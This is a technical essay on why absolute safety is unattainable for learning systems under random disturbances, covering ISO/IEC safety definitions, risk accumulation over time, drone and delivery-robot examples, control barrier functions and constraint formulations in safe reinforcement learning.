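# Why absolute safety is unachievable for learning systems in stochastic environments

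## What absolute safety would require, and what standards mean by "safe"

Absolute safety is the complete absence of risk, so a system has it only if harm cannot occur. Engineers have long asked whether any machine can have it. The question is harder when the machine acts in a stochastic environment, where the next state depends partly on chance whatever the machine does, and harder still when the machine must learn by acting there. Driverless cars and AI models that carry out tasks for their users work in such environments. In general, nobody can guarantee that a system of this kind will never cause harm. Mathematicians can prove zero risk within some models of the world, though, and much of the subject concerns how far those proofs apply outside the models.

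### What the standards promise

Industry settled the practical side of the question decades ago, mostly by promising less than absolute safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish Guide 51, which committees use when they write safety clauses into standards for products, processes and services. Its second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), states that "There can be no absolute safety: some risk will remain". It defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, where risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Harm covers injury to people and damage to their health, to property or to the environment. Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures, and tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context under the current values of their society. A chainsaw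 can count as safe under this definition even though everyone involved knows that chainsaws will injure somebody this year.

ISO/IEC advised standards writers to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives because readers outside the field are likely to take them as a guarantee of freedom from risk. It recommended naming the objective instead, for example "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

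The current edition of ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* is the third, published in 2014 and confirmed by ISO/IEC in July 2025. Its definition of safety, "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", is little changed. It now explains that all products and systems include hazards and therefore carry some residual risk, where the earlier text flatly denied that absolute safety was possible. It keeps absolute safety as an ideal to be balanced against what is achievable. It also says that "safe" means protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm, and not, as the general public thinks, from all hazards. This meaning excludes hazards that nobody has thought of, and a machine that learns may well do things its designers never thought of.

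This usage is a convention backed by long experience, and some safety professionals reject it. Manuele and Main's *On Acceptable Risk*, in EHS Today, describes practitioners on a hazard analysis course who held that zero risk is the legitimate goal in a workplace. Their instructor could not persuade them otherwise. Manuele and Main side with the instructor, but conclude only that zero risk is unattainable "for hazards that cannot be eliminated". Some hazards can be eliminated, as when a workshop stops using a flammable solvent and so no longer risks that solvent catching fire. Zero risk is therefore sometimes attainable for a single hazard, but that does not justify claiming it for all hazards, including those nobody has identified.

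The philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson distinguished absolute from relative safety in 2006. A thing is absolutely safe only if it poses no risk, while relative safety comes in degrees. Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering* describes relative safety as harm being unlikely but not impossible, and attributes many misunderstandings between experts and the public to shifts between the two senses. An engineer who calls a plant safe and a neighbour who then feels deceived by a minor leak may both be using the word correctly. Hansson favours keeping both concepts because the absolute one describes the ideal that engineers approach.

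### Three strengths of claim

Even "no risk whatsoever" turns out to be ambiguous once probability comes in. A claim of safety can have any of three strengths:

1. Impossibility: harm cannot happen.
2. Probability zero: the chance of harm is exactly nothing.
3. Bounded probability: the chance of harm is at most a stated number over a stated horizon, meaning the length of time, or the number of steps or uses, that the claim covers.

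In standard probability theory, an event with probability zero is not necessarily impossible. The usual example is a dart that is equally likely to land in any of infinitely many positions. If each position had the same positive probability, however small, the probabilities of enough positions would add up to more than one, which the axioms forbid. Each position therefore has probability zero, yet the dart lands in one of them.

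Many philosophers, including Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, have found this unacceptable and proposed that only impossible events should get probability zero, a principle they call regularity. It is achievable if one allows infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows a problem with this, using an infinite sequence of spokes drawn from the centre of the dartboard to its edge, each one radian round from the last. No two spokes coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and no whole number of one-radian turns adds up to a whole number of full turns. Rotating the entire set by one radian moves every spoke onto the next and leaves the first position empty, so the rotated set is the original minus one spoke. Regularity then requires the rotated set to have a smaller probability, although it has the same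 shape. The probability of hitting the set would therefore depend on its orientation, no matter how carelessly somebody threw the dart.

Timothy Williamson had earlier used coin tosses to argue that an endless run of heads has probability zero. A run starting from the second toss should be as probable as one starting from the first, but it must also be twice as probable because it needs one head fewer. Only zero satisfies both conditions. Howson (2019) disputes this in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument*, so the philosophical question remains open.

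Proofs about safety mostly use standard probability theory, in which being safe with probability one, or "almost surely", is slightly weaker than being safe in every possible history. A system proved almost surely safe may still fail in some histories, but those histories have a total probability of zero. If a model has finitely many outcomes, each with positive probability, no such histories exist and the two claims are equivalent. They can differ when the model includes continuous quantities, such as positions and voltages, or time that never ends. Few engineers would worry about this difference. The gap between zero probability of failure and a small, bounded one matters more, because small probabilities add up when a system acts repeatedly.

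### Acting, learning and the accumulation of risk

The standard mathematical description of a system that acts under chance is the Markov decision process. Take an insulin pump that reads a patient's glucose level every five minutes and chooses a dose. The glucose level is the state and the dose is the action. The next level depends partly on the dose and partly on meals and exercise that the pump cannot see. A Markov decision process consists of the possible states, the possible actions and, for every pairing of the two, the probability of each state that might come next, usually with a reward that scores how well things are going. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. (Insulin from an earlier dose goes on working for hours, so an honest model has to count recent doses as part of the state.)

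A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either a dose or a probability for each possible dose. Under a fixed policy, the system moves through a random sequence of states. The safe set consists of the states that do no harm, and the system fails if it leaves that set.

The designer of an ordinary controller knows the probabilities that govern the process, or treats them as known, and fixes the policy in advance. A learning system has to estimate those probabilities from the results of its own actions, and it changes its policy as the estimates improve. If the system sets drug doses, for example, the most direct evidence of how a patient responds to a large dose comes from giving that patient one, so a mistake made while learning can harm the patient. Learning also makes the system harder to assess, because its policy may change after it has been tested.

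Suppose now that a system, learning or not, has some probability *p* of failing at each step, provided it has not failed already. It survives one step with probability 1 − *p* and survives *T* steps with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. The chance of at least one failure within *T* steps is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*.

A failure probability is of little use to a patient without a time horizon. If *p* is one in a million and a controller acts ten times a second, *T* is 864,000 for one day, and the chance of a failure that day is about 58%. Over a week it is above 99%. At one in a billion per step, the chance of failure is below 0.1% over a day but roughly 27% over a year of continuous running. The insulin pump acts only 288 times a day, so at one in a million per step it would get through most days, and most years, without failure. Its chance of failing at least once in ten years would still be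 about 65%.

If *p* is exactly zero, the formula gives zero for every *T*, which is why a proof that the risk is zero is so much more valuable than a claim that it is one in a billion.

The formula assumes that the chance of failure is the same at every step, which can be wrong in either direction. A factory defect doesn't fit this assumption, because a unit either has the defect from the start or doesn't, and running a sound unit for longer will not introduce it. Risk can also shrink with time. If the chance of failure falls at every step, and falls fast enough that the chances add up to a finite sum, the system has a positive probability of never failing. A system that learns from near misses might achieve something like this, unless learning cannot reduce some part of the risk. There are proofs that random disturbances with no upper limit on their size eventually drive a controlled system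 out of its safe set.

### Where the remaining risk comes from

Residual risk can come from chance disturbances like these, from ignorance of the world, or from errors in the model people use to reason about it.

Engineers call chance in the world aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. More data reduces only the second. Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describe the usual predicament as "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality", and their simplest example shows how the two combine. A structure's strength has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load on it has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the load exceeds the strength with probability 0.0027. That figure accounts only for chance, because it assumes exact knowledge of all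 four numbers, which nobody has. If the true mean strength is 45, the same calculation gives about 1%, nearly four times as much. The failure probability is therefore itself uncertain, which a single figure doesn't show.

The probabilities of rare failures are especially hard to estimate. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, points out that test data on materials often cannot distinguish between two families of probability curve, because the curves agree well enough in the middle, where the data are, but can differ enormously at the extremes, where failures occur. Human behavior adds to the difficulty. Drivers have responded to better brakes by driving faster or braking later, and no engineer can put a meaningful probability on such reactions to a design that nobody has used yet. Möller (2005), in *Analysing Safety*, concludes that every evaluation of risk in such settings is an estimate, so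 a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable.

Model error could count as one more kind of ignorance. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, files it that way in its guidance on probabilistic risk assessment, alongside uncertainty about parameters and about completeness, meaning whatever the analysis left out. It deserves a place of its own here because it affects zero-risk claims more directly than anything else does. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the observation that a calculated probability of catastrophe is really a probability on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the soundness of the argument. Then

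P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the probability of the catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the total probability is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

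A one-in-a-thousand chance that an argument is flawed is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one and ten papers in a thousand would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and retraction catches only the flaws that people notice. They divide an argument's soundness into the adequacy of the background theory, the adequacy of the model and the correctness of the calculation. An argument that is 99.9% reliable on each count is about 99.7% reliable overall. Calculations fail more often than one might like. For example, a widely used search routine in the standard Java libraries had a bug that appears only on very large lists, and nobody found it for nine years.

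If the argument behind a moderate risk estimate is in doubt, the true risk could as easily be lower than the estimate as higher. But an estimate of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower, and an estimate of zero leaves none.

A proof of zero risk establishes that P(*X* | *A*) = 0, but P(*X*) can still be greater than zero. For example, if an insulin pump's reservoir never holds enough to harm the patient, then no policy can deliver a harmful overdose, whatever the pump learns and however the glucose readings vary. Inside that model, the risk of overdose is exactly zero. The proof depends on the size of the reservoir, on the patient's tolerance not changing, and on nobody refilling the pump too soon. People can only check these facts about a particular pump and patient by inspection and experience, which never provide certainty. The thesis that absolute safety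 is unachievable is therefore a claim about what anyone can know about a system operating in the world, not a theorem about all models.

The effort isn't hopeless either, because a second, independent argument reduces the doubt. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But independence is hard to achieve when the same people write both arguments from the same data. Engineers get similar protection by building a second safeguard. Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship and a calculation that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life saved. Hansson would have the engineer fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. Four of the *Titanic*'s sixteen compartments could flood without danger, and the ship had lifeboats for about half the people on board.

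## A controlled system in random noise

A drone hovers between two walls while the air pushes it about. Let *x* be its distance from the midline in units of 10 cm, positive to the right and negative to the left. Ten times a second the controller removes half of the displacement and the air adds a random push *w*:

*x*(*t*+1) = 0.5·*x*(*t*) + *w*(*t*).

The drone starts on the midline and is safe while |*x*| ≤ 2. Whether it ever hits a wall depends entirely on what kind of noise *w* is.

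### Three kinds of noise

Suppose no push is larger than 1 in either direction. At the worst safe position, *x* = 2, the controller brings the drone back to 1, and the air can push it back to 2 at most. The same holds on the left. The drone therefore never leaves the safe set, regardless of the order or probability of the pushes. Control theorists call the interval from −2 to 2 a robust invariant set, a set of states that the system never leaves under any disturbance within the assumed limits.

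Now suppose the pushes are Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. Most are far smaller than 1, but any size is possible. The variance *v* of the drone's position settles where the noise adds as much as the controller removes, so *v* = 0.25*v* + 0.09, which gives *v* = 0.12 and a standard deviation of about 0.346. The walls are then 5.77 standard deviations away. The probability that a normal variable lies at least that far out in either direction is 7.8 × 10⁻⁹, or about one step in 129 million. At ten steps a second, the drone hits a wall after about 149 days on average. Excursions can come in clusters, which delays the first one slightly, but here the correction is well under 1%. The chance of a hit on the first day is about 0.7%.

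Finally, suppose every push is at most 1, except that a gust of size 5 arrives with probability 10⁻⁹ at each step. Half of any safe displacement is at most 1, so every gust leaves the drone at least 4 units from the midline, well past the wall. Nothing else causes an exit, so the average wait for one is a billion steps, or 100 million seconds, which is a little over three years.

The five-month figure depends heavily on the size of the noise. For systems of this type with Gaussian noise, *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes* (2012) proves that, as the noise shrinks, the logarithm of the average exit time grows like one over twice the variance of the position, with the walls at distance 1. The exit time is therefore exponentially sensitive to the noise. If the standard deviation of the pushes is 0.2 instead of 0.3, the same calculation gives an average of roughly 670 million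 years. If it is 0.4, the average is under two hours. These figures all assume that the bell curve still holds nearly six standard deviations out, where there are usually no data, as Hansson observed of materials.

Would measuring the air help? A million readings take about 28 hours. If none of them exceeds 1, the engineer can rule out the Gaussian noise, which would have produced some 860 larger pushes by then. But the engineer can't rule out the gusts. If the gusts are real, the chance of seeing none in a million readings is 99.9%, so anyone who thought beforehand that gusts were as likely as not would still think so afterwards, to within a fraction of a percentage point. A drone that can never hit a wall and a drone that will probably hit one within a few years have produced the same record. (Makers of driverless cars face the same difficulty when they try to show safety from miles driven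 without a crash.)

### Why unbounded noise forces an exit

The controller in this example is crude because it removes only half of the displacement. A better controller would delay the exit, but no controller of this kind can prevent it if the noise is Gaussian.

Assume that the air's pushes on the drone are independent, that they all follow the same distribution with positive density everywhere, and that the controller acts before it observes each push. The controller may remember everything that has happened, learn from it and use unlimited force. Each action amounts to choosing the position *y* where the drone would end up in still air. The push *w* then moves the drone to *y* + *w*.

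1. To stay safe, the push must lie between −2 − *y* and 2 − *y*, an interval of length 4.
2. If that interval begins at or below zero, it ends at or below 4, so any push greater than 4 causes an exit. If it begins above zero, any negative push causes an exit.
3. The chance of exit is therefore at least *q*, the smaller of P(*w* > 4) and P(*w* < 0). Both are positive because the density is positive everywhere, and neither depends on *y*.
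4. The chance of surviving *T* steps is at most (1 − *q*)^*T*, which tends to zero as *T* grows.

The drone therefore leaves the safe set in finite time with probability one. For the Gaussian noise, one can calculate the smallest possible chance of exit exactly. The best policy is to aim for the midline at every step. The drone then exits only if a push is larger than 2, which has probability 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ at each step. A perfect controller would extend the average time to exit from five months to about 120 years. That may be enough for a drone, but neither more force nor more learning can reduce the risk per step any further.

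The argument also holds in several dimensions, as long as the safe set has a limit in at least one direction in which the noise acts. For example, noise that pushes a drone sideways in an endless corridor will eventually drive it into a wall. The result is well known in safe control. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues, 2023) explains that the noise will eventually produce a value large enough to force the system out of the safe set in a single step. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) calls the probability of eventual failure "trivially 1".

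Step 2 of the proof fails if the safe set has no far side, because the safe pushes no longer fit in an interval of fixed length, so the chance of exit at each step has no positive minimum. For example, a robot might start 2 metres from a cliff and walk directly away from it, covering 1 metre per step with a Gaussian error of 0.3 metres. The error is unbounded, but the chance that the robot ever falls is less than one in 10¹⁹, because each step takes it to a place where a fall would require a more extreme error.

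### How large the largest push can be

A critic could fairly object that the force of real wind does not have a positive probability density everywhere. Air cannot push a drone with unlimited force, so the Gaussian tail is an artefact of the model, and we may learn little about drones from a theorem that depends on it.

The premise is right, but a limit on the noise helps only if it is low enough. Let the largest possible push be *b*. If the air repeatedly pushes the drone that hard in one direction, the drone approaches 2*b*, where the controller's correction balances the push. With *b* = 1, that point is at the wall. With *b* = 1.1, four pushes at full strength take the drone from the midline to 1.1, then 1.65, then 1.925, then 2.06, which is past the wall. If pushes close to the maximum have any positive probability, such a run will eventually occur, so a limit of 1.1 can't guarantee that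 the drone will stay safe forever any more than no limit can.

A recent theorem makes this general. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, consider a system that moves in discrete steps under these assumptions:

- The next state is a known, continuous function of the present state and the disturbance. (A fixed controller forms part of this function.)
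- The disturbances are independent draws from one distribution, which nobody needs to know.
- They lie in a known compact set, meaning one that is bounded and includes its own boundary. Every neighbourhood of every point in that set has positive probability.
- The safe set is compact too.

Then the system has a positive probability of staying safe forever from at least one starting state if the safe set contains a non-empty robust invariant set. Otherwise, that probability is zero from every starting state.

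A system that starts in a robust invariant set never leaves it, which proves one direction. For the other, let *V*(*x*) be the probability of staying safe forever from state *x*, and suppose it is positive somewhere. Wu and colleagues show that *V* then reaches a largest value *m* somewhere in the safe set. The value of *V* at any safe state is the average of its values at the possible next states, with unsafe states counting as zero. At a state where *V* equals *m*, that average is *m* and no value in it exceeds *m*, so almost every next state must also have the value *m*. The states with value *m* therefore form a set that the system almost surely never leaves. If some permitted disturbance could carry the system out of this set, then by continuity all sufficiently similar disturbances would also carry it out. Together they would have positive probability, which contradicts "almost surely".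 So no permitted disturbance can carry the system out, and the set is robustly invariant.

The best starting state therefore has a probability of either zero or one of staying safe forever. Other states can have probabilities in between. In one of the paper's examples, the safe set is a disc, and the noise grows with distance from the centre. The largest robust invariant set is a smaller disc with a tenth of the area. For a starting point outside the smaller disc, Wu and colleagues use sampled disturbances to certify at least a 94% chance of staying safe forever. The chance is high because the system will probably drift into the smaller disc before it can leave the larger one.

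If pushes on the drone are at most 1, the whole safe interval is invariant and the drone stays safe forever with probability one. Adding a fatal gust with probability 10⁻⁹, or even 10⁻⁹⁰, reduces that probability to zero. Over an infinite horizon, all that matters about a fatal disturbance is whether it can occur. The theorem therefore gives a very strong guarantee when the engineer knows the limit on the pushes, but that guarantee is worthless if the limit is a guess.

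Sometimes engineers can enforce a limit physically, with a mechanical stop, a fuse or the small reservoir of an insulin pump. More often they have to infer it from measurements, and even a million calm readings reveal little about the extremes. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) notes that disturbances with known bounds are uncommon in practice. Engineers can raise the assumed limit to be safe, but this makes the analysis more cautious. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2025) points out that worst-case analysis can be overly conservative even when the noise is bounded, because the worst case hardly ever happens. A drone that had to withstand the worst conceivable gust at every moment might never be allowed near a wall.

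### A probability-one guarantee that failed

The exit proof assumes that the controller chooses its action before each push. A controller that reacted continuously could begin to resist a push as soon as it started, so absolute safety might seem achievable in continuous time. For a while the literature contained a theorem to that effect.

The theorem concerned control barrier functions, a popular tool in robotics. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary, for example the distance to the nearest wall. The controller may then take any action as long as *h* never falls at a rate greater than its current value. Without noise, this works because the system must approach the boundary more slowly the closer it gets. At worst *h* shrinks exponentially, so it never reaches zero.

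*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Clark, 2020) extended the method to systems with Gaussian noise by applying the same condition to the expected rate of change of *h*. The paper, published in *Automatica* in 2021, included a theorem that a controller satisfying this condition keeps the system safe for all time with probability one.

*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gives a simple counterexample to the theorem. Take Brownian motion, the continuous random jitter of a particle with no drift and no control, and call the particle safe while its position *x* is at least zero. Let *h* = *x*. The expected rate of change of *h* is zero, which is at least −*h* throughout the safe set, so the theorem's condition holds and the particle should, with probability one, never become negative. In fact, its position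 at any later time is normally distributed around the starting point. A particle that starts at 1 reaches zero within one unit of time with probability 32%, within a hundred units with probability 92%, and eventually with probability one.

The error was in the proof's use of induction. The proof cut time into intervals at the moments when *h* crossed a chosen level, then established the result for one interval after another. That covers all of time only if the crossings are spread out. But when Brownian motion reaches a level, it crosses it infinitely often in the next instant, so the induction goes through infinitely many intervals without getting past that moment. The error stood for about two years in a formal proof in a good journal, and five later papers cited by So and colleagues had used the guarantee. This is the kind of flaw that Ord and colleagues had in mind when they warned against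 taking a calculated probability at face value.

So and colleagues repaired the condition using a second kind of barrier from Clark's paper, which grows to infinity at the boundary instead of shrinking to zero. They found a new proof that this barrier does ensure safety with probability one, and from it derived a corrected condition for *h*, with an extra term that grows without limit near the boundary. The controller has to push the system back harder and harder as *h* shrinks, and they worked out how fast that push must grow. The result depends on the ratio of the push (the average speed away from the boundary) to the variance that the noise adds per unit of time. If this ratio grows at least as fast as 1/(2*h*), the system never reaches the boundary. If it grows more slowly, say in proportion to 1/√*h*, the system can still get out, even though the push again has no upper limit. This assumes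 that the noise does not vanish near the boundary.

The weakest push that makes a boundary unreachable makes it as hard to hit as a single point on a plane. A particle in Brownian motion on a plane will almost surely never hit a given point, although it comes arbitrarily close. Its distance *h* from the point behaves exactly like a one-dimensional Brownian motion with an outward push of 1/(2*h*), which is the threshold.

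No motor can supply such a push. Suppose the noise adds a variance of 1 square centimetre per second. At 1 cm from the wall, the controller must drive the drone away at half a centimetre per second, which is easy. At a thousandth of a millimetre the speed must be 50 metres per second, and at a millionth of a millimetre, 50 kilometres per second. The controller must also act without delay. Cosner and colleagues note that continuous-time models in effect assume a controller with infinite bandwidth, whereas a real one reads its sensors and issues commands at intervals. If the push has a maximum and the noise does not fade, a system in a bounded safe set again has some minimum chance of escaping each second, so it eventually escapes.

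In *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) give other sufficient conditions for safety with probability one. They also propose a version of the barrier function that yields a probability of staying in the safe set instead, which is usually more useful for machines with real motors.

### What a finite horizon buys

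The goal in most work on noisy systems is now a stated probability of staying safe over a stated number of steps. This is achievable, but the quality of the result depends heavily on the method.

Mathiesen and colleagues use a barrier function *B* that is never negative and is at least 1 wherever the system is unsafe. If *B* is at most *γ* at the start and its expected value grows by at most *β* per step, the chance of failure within *H* steps is at most *γ* + *βH*. For the drone in Gaussian noise, the obvious choice is *B* = *x*²/4, which starts at zero and has an expected growth of at most 0.09/4 = 0.0225 per step. After 45 steps, or four and a half seconds, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative, even though the drone lasts five months on average. The bound is correct but loose because this barrier is a poor choice. To find better barriers, they train neural networks and then check the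 conditions mathematically. On a model of a moving vehicle, they certified an 87% chance of safety where an established method certified 0% or failed to finish.

Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, instead calculate how far noise is likely to push the system from its noise-free path at any time within the horizon. They then shrink the safe set by that distance and check that the noise-free path stays inside the smaller set. Their formula for one-dimensional systems guarantees the Gaussian drone a 99% chance of staying safe for about 2.4 hours. The true figure is about 36 hours, so the guarantee is conservative but usable.

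The margin also grows very slowly with time. To guarantee a 99.9% chance of safety for one day, the walls must be 22.6 cm from the midline instead of 20 cm. For a year, they must be 25.5 cm away. No finite distance is enough to guarantee that chance forever.

### When the risk keeps falling

A system can carry some risk every month and still never fail. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% in the first month and halves every month after that. The monthly risks add up to 1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …, which never exceeds 2%. The chance of ever failing can't be greater than that sum, so the system has at least a 98% chance of running forever without a failure.

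This doesn't contradict the exit proof, which depends on a fixed minimum risk at every step. The robot walking away from the cliff faces no such minimum, and neither does the system in the disc that probably drifts into its invariant set, where nothing can go wrong.

Falling risk is not enough, however. If the monthly risk is 1% divided by the number of the month, it also tends to zero, but the sum 1% + 0.5% + 0.33% + … grows without limit, and failure is eventually certain if the months are independent. The chance of having failed reaches one half only after about 10³⁰ months, which is longer than any machine or planet will last, so this eventual certainty can matter less in practice than a 2% chance of failure soon.

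The objection therefore depends on whether the risk has a floor above zero. If the system faces a constant risk of one in a million per month in addition to the halving risk, it is certain to fail eventually, after about a million months on average. Learning may keep halving the risk that comes from ignorance, but it can't do the same for the risk that comes from random air movement. For the drone in Gaussian noise, a controller that has learned everything there is to learn still faces a risk of 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ at every step, and lowering it further would require calmer air or more space between the walls.

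## A delivery robot and five ways to write its safety requirement

If some risk remains at every step, the designer has to decide what to count and then how much risk to accept. For example, a robot might carry parcels along a pavement beside a cycle lane. Each delivery takes 1,000 one-second steps, and each step in the cycle lane is a violation. Two robots, A and B, have each made 1,000 deliveries. Robot A entered the lane in ten deliveries, for one second each time, while Robot B entered it in one delivery and stayed for ten seconds.

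Each robot has ten violations in a million steps. We assume that these records match the true long-run frequencies and that a violation is equally likely at any step of a delivery. Which robot is safer then depends on how the requirement is written.

### Five requirements

Research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, mostly limits the expected number of violations. This turns a Markov decision process into a constrained one, where each step has a cost as well as a reward, and the policy must maximize reward while keeping the expected total cost of a run within a limit. Wachi, Shen and Sui's *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) attributes the popularity of this approach to cost having the same mathematical form as reward, which lets an algorithm combine the two into one score. If each violation costs 1,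 both robots have an expected cost of 0.01 per delivery, so both would meet a given limit or both would fail it. The same is true of a limit on the chance of a violation at each step, because that chance is one in 100,000 for both.

A per-delivery limit, which control theorists call a joint chance constraint, caps the probability that a delivery contains any violation. That probability is 1% for robot A and 0.1% for robot B, so only B meets a limit of 0.5%.

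Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is here the average number of violations per delivery in the worst cases, and the designer chooses what share of deliveries counts as worst. In the worst 10% of deliveries, both robots average 0.1 violations. They remain tied until the share falls below 1%. In the worst 0.5%, or five deliveries in 1,000, A averages one violation and B averages two. Only A would meet a limit of 1.5 at that share.

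The strictest requirement is that violations have probability zero, and both robots fail it. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) point out that limits on expected cost, tail risk or small probabilities cannot express such a hard constraint. Their algorithms can learn to satisfy it, but only by allowing some unsafe events during training.

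| Quantity limited | Robot A | Robot B | Which robot it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected violations per delivery | 0.01 | 0.01 | Neither |
| Chance of a violation at each step | 0.001% | 0.001% | Neither |
| Chance of any violation in a delivery | 1% | 0.1% | B |
| Average violations in the worst 0.5% of deliveries | 1 | 2 | A |
| Violations with probability zero | Fails | Fails | Neither |

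The right choice depends on the harm. If the danger is that the robot startles a cyclist as it enters the lane, the number of entries matters and B is safer. If the danger is that the robot blocks the lane too long for an approaching cyclist to avoid it by braking, A may be safer.

A designer can also allow a few violations per delivery and limit the chance of exceeding that budget, as *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) does. If the budget is five violations, robot A never exceeds it and robot B exceeds it in 0.1% of deliveries. Robot A then meets the requirement even when the allowed probability is zero, because breaking the requirement now takes six violations instead of one.

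### What a limit can hide or encourage

In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) measured how far a policy's worst episodes can exceed its average cost. They tested five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps and a cost budget of 25. They ran each trained policy 100 times and averaged the costs of the ten worst episodes. On one task, constrained policy optimization had an average cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. No algorithm brought the average for the worst tenth within budget on any task.

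Stricter constraints did not solve this where hazards were dense. The robots almost stopped earning reward before their worst episodes came within budget. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, however, several methods controlled the worst episodes without losing much performance. Tetteh and Fleming suggest the difference is whether a policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and productive.

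Approximations can also change the ranking. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) limits the probability of exceeding a cost budget using Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the mean and variance of the cost. If the variance is *v* and the threshold lies *k* above the mean, the probability of reaching the threshold is at most *v*/(*v* + *k*²). For at least one violation in a delivery, this bound is 1% for robot A, which is the exact probability. For robot B it is about 9%, although the true probability is 0.1%, because ten violations at once produce a large variance. Both bounds are valid, but choosing the robot with the lower bound would mean choosing robot A, which enters the lane in ten times as many deliveries.

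When a controller is also trying to save money, a per-delivery limit can lead it to give up on some deliveries. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, give an example with a single decision. Not trying costs nothing and always fails, while trying costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the requirement is a 25% chance of success, the cheapest policy is to toss a coin and try only on heads, so the controller fails as often as the requirement allows. In their simulation of a delivery robot, the standard method likewise gave up on some deliveries to save energy.

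Schmid and colleagues propose counting only the costs of safe runs, so that a plan can't lower its cost by failing on purpose. In the coin example, always trying, which succeeds half the time, then becomes as good as tossing the coin. They consider the usual method reasonable when violations are reversible, as when an office reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C. But an airline planning its routes should not treat the fuel that a crashed aircraft no longer burns as a saving.

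### From steps to deliveries

Suppose the designer wants at most a 1% chance of any violation in a delivery but can control only the risk at each step. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality, or the union bound). So if a delivery takes 1,000 steps, it is enough to limit the risk at each step to 1%/1,000, or one in 100,000, even if the steps are not independent.

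Robot A's risk per delivery equals the bound, since 1,000 steps at one in 100,000 add up to 1%. The sum for robot B is also 1%, but the robot's true risk per delivery is 0.1%, because the sum counts each bad delivery ten times. A robot that spent the whole of one delivery in every 100,000 in the cycle lane would have the same risk per step, but a risk per delivery of only 0.001%. The same risk per step is therefore compatible with risks per delivery that differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Liu and colleagues warn that the union bound can be conservative over long horizons, and that it does not apply in continuous time, where there are no separate steps to add up.

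The same calculation works for longer horizons. For at most a 1% chance of any violation in 1,000 deliveries, the limit would be one in 100,000 per delivery and one in 100 million per step. If deliveries are independent, robot B has a 63% chance of at least one bad delivery in 1,000, and robot A is almost certain to have one.

A limit of zero needs no such conversion. Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a budget that must hold with probability one into a rule that each step's cost must not exceed what is left of the budget, so the robot only has to keep a running count of the cost so far.

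### Barrier certificates

The union bound is no help over an infinite horizon unless the risk at each step shrinks fast enough. A stochastic barrier certificate can bound the chance of ever failing without estimating the risk of each step. It is a function *B* of the system's state that meets three conditions:

- *B* is never negative.
- *B* is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any state that is not unsafe, the expected value of *B* after the next step is no higher than its present value.

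The chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the starting value of *B*.

To see why, let the starting value be *γ* and suppose the robot stops for good as soon as it enters the cycle lane. After any number of steps, the expected value of *B* is still at most *γ*. Let *p* be the probability that the robot has entered the lane by then. Those cases contribute at least *p* × 1 to the expected value, and the remaining cases contribute at least zero, so *p* is at most *γ*. Since this holds for every number of steps, the probability that the robot ever enters the lane is also at most *γ*. This result is called Ville's inequality. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and cannot borrow has at most a 1% chance of ever holding £100.

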